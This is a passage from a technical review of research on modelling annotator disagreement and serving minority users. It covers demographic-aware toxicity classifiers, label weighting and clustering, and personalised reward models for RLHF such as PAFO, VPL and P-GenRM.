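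Another of their results is harder to explain this way. A model that knew only an annotator's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem also had an error of 0.79. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of these answers, with a standard deviation of 142. This implies that some combinations were very common and that the average annotator belonged to a group of about 680 people. The model couldn't have told most of those people apart, so at least some of the improvement probably came from patterns they shared.

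The paper gives no margins of error for its scores, and some look unreliable. Adding gender alone raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0, although the model could have ignored an unhelpful trait. Four models, each using a different single trait, had identical scores on all three of the paper's measures, which suggests that some of them failed to learn the task. Similar training problems could explain the increase in error from 0.88 to 0.92 with identifiers.

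### When traits act as a name

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that separates learning about groups from recognising individuals. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations, and sentiment. The data contain 147,648 labels from 2,614 people. Annotators gave an average of 350 labels each for safety and between 41 and 50 for each of the other four tasks.

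One version of the model received only the text. The others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an annotator identifier, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain their results.

They also split the data in two ways. In one split, the test texts were new but the annotators had appeared in training. Traits improved macro-F1 slightly but consistently on all five tasks, while identifiers improved it much more. Adding traits to identifiers made no substantial difference.

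In the other setting, the annotators were new, and neither traits nor identifiers improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone. Identifiers can't help with new annotators, but traits should be most useful there, because the model has only their group membership to distinguish them. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea of using group membership as a substitute for missing labels.

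To find out why traits had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of traits was unique in the test set with people who had the most common combinations. The gains went mainly to people with unique combinations, and the others saw no consistent or substantial gain. If only one annotator is a Black man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, and the model can link his labeling habits to it without learning anything about Black men or graduates in general.

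The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that people with rare combinations of traits may have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly. No test on new annotators can rule this out, because someone whose combination is unique can't appear in both the training and test data. The researchers consider identification more likely because identifiers helped so much more than traits.

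### Two readings of the conflict

Most of the apparent benefit of demographics may come from recognising individual annotators. This fits the results for new annotators and unique combinations of traits. It also fits the jury learning results, where annotator identities gave a large gain and traits alone gave a much smaller one. An earlier paper on the ecological fallacy, which shares some authors with *Beyond Demographics*, also found that demographics added nothing to annotator identifiers.

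Annotators' traits may contain little information about most labels. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which these traits explained less than 10% of the variance in labels on several datasets. If group averages captured 10% of the variance between people, using them instead of the overall average would reduce the typical error for an annotator with no labels by about 5%. The real reduction could be larger, because some of the variance in labels comes from differences between texts, and groups might explain a larger share of the rest.

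Alternatively, group patterns may exist but be hard to learn from a small pool of annotators. Even with a thousand labels from one older woman, a model can learn a lot about her but little about older women in general. In the tests on new annotators, the sentiment model learned from 1,036 people and the others from between 86 and 354. The toxicity data have more than 17,000 annotators, which makes it easier to learn how groups differ.

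*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for using group membership as a substitute for missing labels. Its model contains several small networks, called experts. For each prediction, the model selects two or three experts based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics, so people with similar traits can share an expert. On the toxicity data, it had lower error than every competing model in every demographic group.

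Only 40% of annotators overlapped between training and test on those data, compared with 85–92% on the other four datasets, so recognising individuals is a less likely explanation for the result. But the competing models differed in design as well as in their use of demographics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of demographics. On the safety data, where demographics predicted ratings poorly, the new model did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model.

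The choice of traits and texts probably matters too. Orlikowski and colleagues used four general traits, while Fleisig and colleagues found that the most useful single answer was whether someone considers toxic posts a problem, which is an opinion about what the annotators were rating. Group differences also tend to be larger when a text is about the group. Someone's race may make little difference to how they rate an insult about a film but a large difference to how they rate a racist joke. Using group membership to fill in missing labels is easier to defend for such texts than for all comments.

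Fleisig and colleagues attribute the conflicting result on identifiers to language models being better suited to words than to arbitrary codes, but Orlikowski and colleagues also wrote identifiers into the text and found large gains. A simpler explanation may be that Orlikowski and colleagues' model was much larger, had more than twice as many labels per person and had far fewer people to tell apart. Splitting the toxicity data by annotator, with several training runs for each version, would give a much clearer answer.

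None of these experiments shows how the benefit of using group traits changes as the number of labels from an annotator falls from, say, 50 to five. Most also average results across each group, so people like Carla could get worse predictions while their group's score improves.

Xu and colleagues also tried filling in missing labels with artificial ones, generated by a language model from a description of a person's traits. These agreed moderately well with human labels, and the best way to mix the two depended on the dataset. Artificial labels add training data, but they can't show that a particular person disagrees with their group if the description contains only the group's traits.

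### Missing labels that count as "non-toxic"

A more basic problem with borrowing between groups can arise when a dataset treats missing labels as negative. Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Same Same, But Different*, where the groups are the people posts are about, not the annotators. Their model has a shared layer and separate branches for detecting toxicity toward men and toward women.

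The usual training method requires a label for every post in every branch, so a post that attacks only women becomes a "non-toxic" example for the men's branch. That branch learns to classify hateful language about other groups as non-toxic, which makes it less likely to detect similar language about men. Gupta and colleagues call this label contamination.

The training data contain 7,099 toxic posts, of which 3,940 are about men or about both men and women, and 3,159 (about 45%) are about women only. Under the usual method, the men's branch would learn to label those 3,159 posts non-toxic.

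Their solution is a selective loss that ignores posts about other groups:

loss for group k = (1/|D_k|) Σ_{i in D_k} v(y_i) ℓ(y_i, q_ik)

D_k is the set of posts about group k, q_ik is the predicted probability of toxicity, ℓ is cross-entropy, and v(y_i) gives extra weight to the rarer toxic posts. The shared layer still learns from posts about both groups. The table gives recall, the share of toxic posts each model found.

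| Model | Toxic posts about men | Toxic posts about women |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each group | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| Shared layer, usual loss | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Shared layer, selective loss | 28.7% | 31.2% |

Both shared models have the same architecture, so the contaminated labels caused the collapse in recall, not the sharing. Without those labels, the shared model did slightly better than separate models. Men were the smaller group in these data, and their recall rose by 24.5 percentage points, compared with 28.4 for women. The model trained with the selective loss still missed about 70% of toxic posts.

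All the models were about 86% accurate, roughly the score for calling every post non-toxic. Accuracy alone would have hidden the whole difference.

Gupta and colleagues suggest extending the method to annotators' demographics, with each branch predicting one group's labels and ignoring any comment that nobody in the group labelled. The annotator heads of Davani and colleagues already do this for individuals. A selective loss keeps false labels out of a minority's data, but it doesn't provide the missing ones.

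### Grouping annotators by agreement

A model can avoid demographic assumptions if it groups annotators by how they label. Belay and colleagues' clustering method calculates the agreement between each pair of annotators on the items they both labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa. It treats one minus the agreement as the distance between the two annotators, then groups nearby annotators with a standard clustering algorithm. The number of groups is usually the smallest number of annotators who labelled any item.

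In the invented table, Ana, Ben and Carla agree on every comment they share, so this method would group them despite Carla's age. Dev disagrees with Ana on all four comments they share and with Ben and Carla on two of three, so he would probably end up alone. He wouldn't be pulled toward people who think differently, but he would also have nobody to borrow from. Eli's placement would be almost arbitrary because his only label is for a comment everyone agreed on. The method needs a fair number of labels from someone to find their group, so it can't do much for people with few labels, who most need to borrow.

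Only 15 of the study's 40 datasets needed clustering. In the other 25, the same people labelled every item, and each person formed a separate group. Where clustering was needed, a model with one output per group did better than a model with one output per annotator on 11 datasets and worse on four.

These scores measure agreement with the majority label, so they don't show whether small groups gained, and Belay and colleagues report no scores for separate groups or annotators. The Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data give reason to doubt that small groups gained. The three groups had labels on 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 of about 11,200 training texts, so the smallest group had no label on nearly nine texts in ten. Clustering gives its members a shared output with more data than any one of them had, but the group's labels still cover few of the texts.

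A test of whether small groups benefit would compare the predictions for each group with its members' labels taken together, and then with each member's labels separately. The second comparison matters because people in the same group can still disagree, since the algorithm has to assign every annotator to a group, including those whose labels resemble no one else's.

### Copying labels from under-represented groups

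Another way to compensate for missing people is to count the labels of those who are present more than once. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, took this idea from opinion polling. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. It gives each annotator in group s a weight

weight = P_s / S_s

where P_s is the group's share of the population and S_s is its share of the annotators. After rescaling and rounding the weights, the method copies each label until it appears the required number of times.

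The researchers tested PAIR on simulated annotators. They started with real labels for 3,000 tweets and invented a population that was half type A and half type B. If a share p of people would call a tweet offensive, type A calls it offensive with probability p − β and type B with probability p + β, both kept between 0 and 1. The researchers then removed half of type B's labels, leaving each tweet with six labels from type A and three from type B. PAIR copied each of those three labels once, so each type again had six.

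A model that perfectly fits the average label would give these predictions, ignoring the limits:

| Labels for each tweet | Prediction | Distance from type A | Distance from type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from A, 3 from B | p − β/3 | 2β/3 | 4β/3 |
| 6 from A, 3 from B copied once | p | β | β |
| 6 from A, 6 from B | p | β | β |

Copying moves the prediction a quarter of the way toward type B and makes it worse for type A. The model still makes one prediction for everyone, because group membership only determines how often a label counts and isn't an input to the model. Copying therefore can't help type B more without giving that type more weight than its share of the population.

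The results for offensive language matched this calculation. With copying, the predicted probabilities were about as close to the population's votes as with the balanced data, but with the unbalanced data they got further from those votes as β increased. F1 hardly changed, because small shifts in probability rarely change which label is most likely.

Results for hate speech, which was much rarer, were mixed. Copying didn't improve the probabilities overall, though there were signs of improvement on tweets that divided people almost evenly. For some values of β, the unbalanced data gave better results than the balanced data. Eckman and colleagues simulated each dataset only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They did not score the two types of annotator separately.

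Copying corrects the balance between groups but adds no new evidence. A standard formula from survey research gives the number of equally weighted labels that would provide the same precision:

effective number of labels = (Σ weights)² / Σ weights²

For six labels with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2, the result is 144/18, or 8. The copied dataset has 12 labels per tweet but is less precise than the nine original labels would be with equal weights. Weighting the loss directly, as some researchers do for minority users in reward models, has the same limitation.

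The simulation also assumes that annotators of the same type have the same tendencies, so it can't show what happens to dissent within a group. If two of type B's three annotators call a tweet offensive and one doesn't, copying each label once makes the split four to two, and the dissenter is still outvoted.

Large weights are riskier in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population but only 0.5% of the annotators, each of its labels counts ten times. A model could then mistake one member's unusual opinion or careless click for the view of the whole group. Weighting also cannot supply a label for a comment that no member of the group labelled.

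## Minority users in personalised reward models

Chatbot developers also train models on judgements from people who disagree, but they usually collect choices instead of labels. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

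An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking, just as a soft-label model makes one prediction for everyone. A personalised reward model also takes the user as input. Its minority users, like dissenting annotators, are people whose choices often differ from everyone else's.

### Why common preferences dominate training

Let r(x, y) be the score for answer y to prompt x. If a user preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the model's margin for that choice is

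m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The logistic function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) turns the margin into the probability that the user prefers y⁺. Training minimises the pairwise loss, averaged over all choices:

loss = −log σ(m)

Suppose 85% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and let d be A's score minus B's. If the model doesn't know who is choosing, the slope of the average loss is

−0.85 (1 − σ(d)) + 0.15 σ(d) = σ(d) − 0.85

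The first term comes from the majority and the second from the minority. At the start of training, when d is 0, the majority term has a magnitude of 0.425 and the minority term 0.075. The two terms cancel out once the model gives A a probability of 0.85. The model then ranks A first for everyone, which is wrong for every minority user.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of this. A single reward model settles on the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size, and its distance from the best model for one group is at least

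ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the model's features. For equally distinctive groups, this minimum is 2.4 times as large for a group with 5% of the population as for one with 60%.

A personalised model can give each user a different d, so in principle it doesn't have to compromise between users. But everyone's choices train the shared weights, as with annotator heads. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that common preferences therefore still dominate training.

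The imbalance should be worst early in training. Each choice affects the model's updates in proportion to 1 − σ(m), which shrinks as the model learns to predict that choice. Once the model predicts the majority's choices well, the choices it still gets wrong have relatively more influence. Longer training might therefore help a flexible model learn the minority's preferences. Zhao and colleagues trained for only two passes through one dataset and one pass through the other.

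### Two constructed populations

Zhao and colleagues simulated both of their user populations. In Personal-LLM, ten existing reward models score eight answers to each prompt. Each simulated user is a set of weights on those ten models and always prefers the answer with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. The weights came from a distribution that puts nearly all of a user's weight on one model, so each of the 100 users is nearly a copy of one of the ten models. The minority is the 15 users whose choices the other users would make least often.

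In DSP, each prompt has five answers in different styles, and each of 500 users always prefers one style. Of these users, 60% prefer the academic style, 25% prefer the business style, and 5% prefer each of the other three. The users who prefer those three styles form the minority.

The table gives accuracy on new choices. VPL (Variational Preference Learning) summarises a user's past choices in a short vector. GPO (Group Preference Optimization) adds a module that predicts preferences from a few examples. P-RLHF learns a vector for each user and puts it before the text, so the vector's effect can depend on the text.

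| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Giving the reward model the user as input did not by itself help minority users. VPL and GPO did worse for them than the ordinary reward model on Personal-LLM and about as badly on DSP. P-RLHF did far better on both.

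### What accuracy below 50% means

GPO correctly predicts which of two answers the Personal-LLM minority prefers 34% of the time. A model that had learned nothing about the minority would be right about half the time. A score this far below half means that GPO has learned something but applies it the wrong way round, so reversing its predictions would make them right 66% of the time.

On DSP, the majority's preferences are the obvious source of the error. Suppose a model ranks the academic style first, the business style second and the other three below them for every user. It would then reject a minority user's favourite whenever the alternative is academic or business, which is half of the pairs. The other half compare two minority styles, and any fixed order gets half of those right on average. The model's accuracy for minority users would therefore be 25%. The three weakest models scored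 31–34%, which is closer to 25% than to the 50% expected from guessing.

The explanation fits Personal-LLM less well. The ordinary reward model scored 56.7% for the minority there, presumably because even unusual users often agree with the others about which of eight answers is best and which is worst. GPO scored only 34.0% for the minority, and its majority accuracy was just a point higher than the ordinary model's. It may have treated minority users as a particular kind of majority user, which would serve them worse than using the average preferences of all users.

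### PAFO's specialists

PAFO (Pareto Fairness Optimization) aims to improve accuracy for the minority without reducing it for anyone else. It starts with a P-RLHF model trained on everyone's choices, which serves as the majority specialist. Training this model further on only the minority's choices produces a minority specialist.

The final model, called the student, starts as a copy of the minority specialist and trains on everyone's choices. For each choice, it tries to match the margin given by the specialist for that user's group, a technique called distillation. If m_T is the specialist's margin and m_S the student's, then

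loss = α × (pairwise loss) + (1 − α) × cross-entropy(σ(m_T), σ(m_S))

The student needs group labels only during training. Afterwards it works from the user's identifier and a few of their past choices.

The minority specialist scored 86.7% for the minority on Personal-LLM, 16 points more than the model it started from, and 82.7% on DSP. The minority's preferences could therefore be learned from the data, which on Personal-LLM consisted of 300 choices from 15 users. Scarce labels can't be the main reason the other models did so badly. But the specialist's accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5% on Personal-LLM and 49.4% on DSP, even though it still received each user's identifier.

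PAFO's student retained only about 29% of the specialist's improvement over P-RLHF on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP. When the student learned from the majority's specialist for all users, its minority accuracy on Personal-LLM was 71.3%, barely above P-RLHF's.

The paper doesn't test the simpler option of sending minority users to their specialist model and everyone else to the original model. Zhao and colleagues reject separate models because a system in use often won't know a user's group. But every Personal-LLM user in the test had also appeared in training, where the group was known, so the system could have stored it. Separate models would have given 86.7% for the minority and 89.3% for the majority on Personal-LLM, and 82.7% and 78.4% on DSP. That is much better for the minority than PAFO and at most two points worse for the majority. PAFO's advantage would be with new users, but the experiment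 has none.

Reweighting, which counts each minority choice more heavily in the loss, also came close to PAFO. PAFO's lead of 1.7 points on Personal-LLM is five choices out of 300, too few to separate the methods. Zhao and colleagues also tried only mild weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Even the largest raises the minority's share of the loss from 15% to about 19%, whereas a weight of 5.7 would give the two groups equal shares. The results on DSP are better evidence for distillation than those on Personal-LLM, because the majority's score fell two points with reweighting but did not fall with PAFO.

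Reweighting a personalised model can benefit both groups, as it did on Personal-LLM. Copying labels for a model that makes one prediction for everyone, by contrast, helps one group at the other's expense.

### One minority user among eight

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had already compared several of these methods on another version of Personal-LLM. That version has eight users, each of which is a single reward model. The paper defines a minority user as one whose choices match the majority vote less than half the time. Only User 8 meets this definition, matching the majority 33% of the time.

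| Model | User 8 | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 35% | 77% |
| Shared model with the user's ID in the prompt | 36% | 79% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 82% |
| P-RLHF | 57% | 88% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

The shared model scored 35% for User 8, almost exactly the rate at which the majority vote agrees with that user. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a model is applying the majority's preferences to someone who doesn't share them. Adding the user's ID to the prompt made almost no difference.

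P-RLHF and the separate models differ as shrinkage predicts. Learning from other users raised accuracy by about six points for the seven users who had similar users to learn from, and lowered it by 14 points for User 8, who had none. P-RLHF still has the highest average accuracy of the six methods, which hides User 8's loss. However, the evidence for that loss comes from a single simulated user, and the scores have no margins of error.

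GPO's results in the two studies are hard to reconcile. It was the best of the six models for User 8 in Dong and colleagues' study, but the worst of the personalised methods for the minority in PAFO's version of the data. The studies used different language models, and Dong and colleagues had far more data per user. Their smallest training set has 1,000 choices, or 125 per user if divided equally, compared with 20 in PAFO. GPO scored below 50% for two of the other seven users, so its success with User 8 may be partly luck.

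Other comparisons are also inconsistent. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers written to meet or ignore a particular user's stated needs. GPO scored 59–68% across three subject areas, compared with 58–61% for an ordinary reward model fine-tuned on the same data. These scores are averages over all users, but they show that GPO's performance relative to other models depends heavily on the data.

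### When a model ignores the user

VPL's scores in the table match the shared model's for all eight users, not only User 8. Kim and Kim (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. VPL's training rewards accurate predictions but penalises vectors that carry much information about the user. If the text alone predicts most choices well, the model can avoid the penalty by giving everyone nearly the same vector, and it then works as a single reward model.

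Kim and Kim tested for collapse by reversing all of a user's past choices. A model that uses those choices should then produce a very different vector, but a collapsed VPL model's vector stayed the same. On data with four types of simulated user, VPL collapsed at every setting they tried and scored 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for an ordinary reward model. Their repaired version, which trains on each user alongside an imaginary user with opposite choices and pushes the two vectors in opposite directions, scored 61.6%.

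Even when its vector varies between users, VPL can fail to improve much on an ordinary reward model. On data with two types of user, one VPL model that had not collapsed beat the ordinary model by only 0.1 points. Collapse would account for VPL's results in Dong and colleagues' study and on DSP, where VPL was within a point of the ordinary model for the minority. Collapse is a different problem from being outnumbered, and reweighting might not fix it, because a collapsed model has no working input through which to treat minority users differently.

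### P-GenRM and equal accuracy across prototypes

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from real people and seems to show no problem for minority users. Its reward model reads a few of a user's past choices, writes a description of what the user seems to want, and scores new answers against that description. The paper tests the model on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries wrote their own prompts and rated the answers of several chatbots.

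They grouped similar descriptions into clusters called user prototypes, which had between 18 and 930 test choices each. Accuracy was 65.32% when every choice counted equally and 65.21% when every prototype did. If n_k is the number of choices in prototype k, n̄ the average of those numbers, and a_k the accuracy, then

choice-level accuracy − prototype-level accuracy = Cov(n_k, a_k) / n̄

A difference near zero therefore means that accuracy neither rose nor fell systematically with the size of the prototype. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%, but much of that range is probably due to chance. For a typical prototype, with 105 choices, the standard error is about 4.7 points, which is larger than the standard deviation of 4.0 points across prototypes.

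The method seems to explain part of P-GenRM's performance on small prototypes. An ordinary reward model, fine-tuned from a much larger language model, scored 63.4% when every choice counted equally but 60.6% when every prototype did, so it did worse on the smaller prototypes. P-GenRM led it by 1.9 points on the first measure and 4.6 on the second. The comparison may favour P-GenRM, because its own descriptions of users also define the prototypes.

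A prototype groups similar descriptions of users, so the members of a small one may still mostly choose the same answers as everyone else. Each description applies to a user in a particular conversation, so one person can belong to several prototypes. A user like Dev, who disagrees with the people he otherwise resembles, could be in a large prototype whose average doesn't reflect his preferences.

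Dissent is hard to measure directly in PRISM. People wrote their own prompts and rarely judged the same pair of answers, so nobody can count how often a user was outvoted. PAFO and Dong et al. could count this because their simulated users could judge every pair.

PRISM also leaves less room for an accuracy gap between majority and minority users. Overall accuracy there is 65%, so a minority at chance level would be only 15 points behind. On Personal-LLM, where PAFO's majority accuracy is about 90%, it would be 40 points behind.

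P-GenRM can also average a user's score with scores based on the preferences of similar users. On PRISM, 16 scores based on the user's own choices gave an accuracy of 66.7%. Adding eight similar users raised this to 68.1%, but adding 16 lowered it to 64.6%. The formula gives similar users half the total weight however many there are, so accuracy probably fell because the additional users were less similar. Users with unusual preferences would have fewer similar users to draw on, so accuracy for them might start to fall after fewer are added.

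### Real users who disagree with a global model

Without shared pairs, researchers can use an existing reward model as a stand-in for majority opinion. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this with PRISM users from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. The study fine-tuned a general-purpose "global" reward model on each country's choices, then tested the resulting model on all of that country's pairs and on those where the country's raters disagreed with the global model.

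| Training choices | All pairs | Pairs where raters disagreed with the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All of the country's choices | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only choices the global model got wrong | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| The same, with the strongest disagreements counting less | 62.7% | 40.6% |

The subset contains only pairs that the starting model got wrong, so training raised accuracy on it from zero to 27.4%. This score therefore doesn't mean the same thing as the scores below 50% in the simulated populations.

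The third row shows how a high score on dissent can mislead. The global model agrees with the raters on 58.6% of pairs, so each model's accuracy on those pairs can be estimated from the other two figures. The model trained only on disagreements contradicted the global model on 63% of the pairs where the raters disagreed with it and about 65% of the pairs where they agreed, so it hadn't learned when to contradict it. The model trained on all the choices contradicted the global model on 27% and about 13% of these pairs, respectively, so it had learned something about where its country's raters differ.

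Oh and colleagues reduce the weight of the strongest disagreements because they may be errors or extreme opinions, whereas PAFO's reweighting does the reverse. When Oh and colleagues applied their down-weighting to all of a country's choices, accuracy on the disagreements fell from 27.4% to 18.2%. This correction would hurt a genuine dissenter, just as methods that treat unusual labels as noise would hurt Dev. The scores are also averages over each country's raters, so they don't show accuracy for individual users.

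### How far simulated users stand in for people

PAFO and P-GenRM give opposite impressions partly because they define a minority differently, and nobody has applied both definitions to the same users. The method also matters, since P-RLHF and VPL produced very different results on the same data. It is harder to judge whether the large gaps found in simulated populations also exist among real users.

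Simulated users are unusually easy to learn from. The preferences of users in Personal-LLM and DSP never change, so inconsistency doesn't limit accuracy as it does with real annotators. Simulated minorities also differ from the majority in one consistent way, which helps a specialist learn their preferences from a few hundred choices. Only one of the three datasets Dong and colleagues used has human annotators, and it covers summaries of Reddit posts. Its five annotators matched the majority vote 81–87% of the time, so none was a minority user by the paper's definition.

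*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users. It invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was a P-RLHF chatbot fine-tuned on each person's earlier choices, and another was fine-tuned on everyone's choices together. People preferred both to an ordinary chatbot, but the personalised one was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled choices. That small gain is an average, so minority users could still have benefited a lot.

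Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from their profile. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real participants did. But a person's own repeated judgements predicted their individual judgements much better than the simulation did, and the simulated users were far more alike than the real participants. Such simulations may be good enough to choose between chatbots for an average user, but they are likely to miss the differences that make someone a minority user.

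PAFO's users follow fixed formulas, so they differ more sharply than the characters GPT-4o role-played and are more consistent than real people. The experiments show that a personalised reward model can fail a minority whose preferences are perfectly learnable, but not how common such minorities are among real users, or whether a specialist could reach 87% for people who sometimes contradict themselves.
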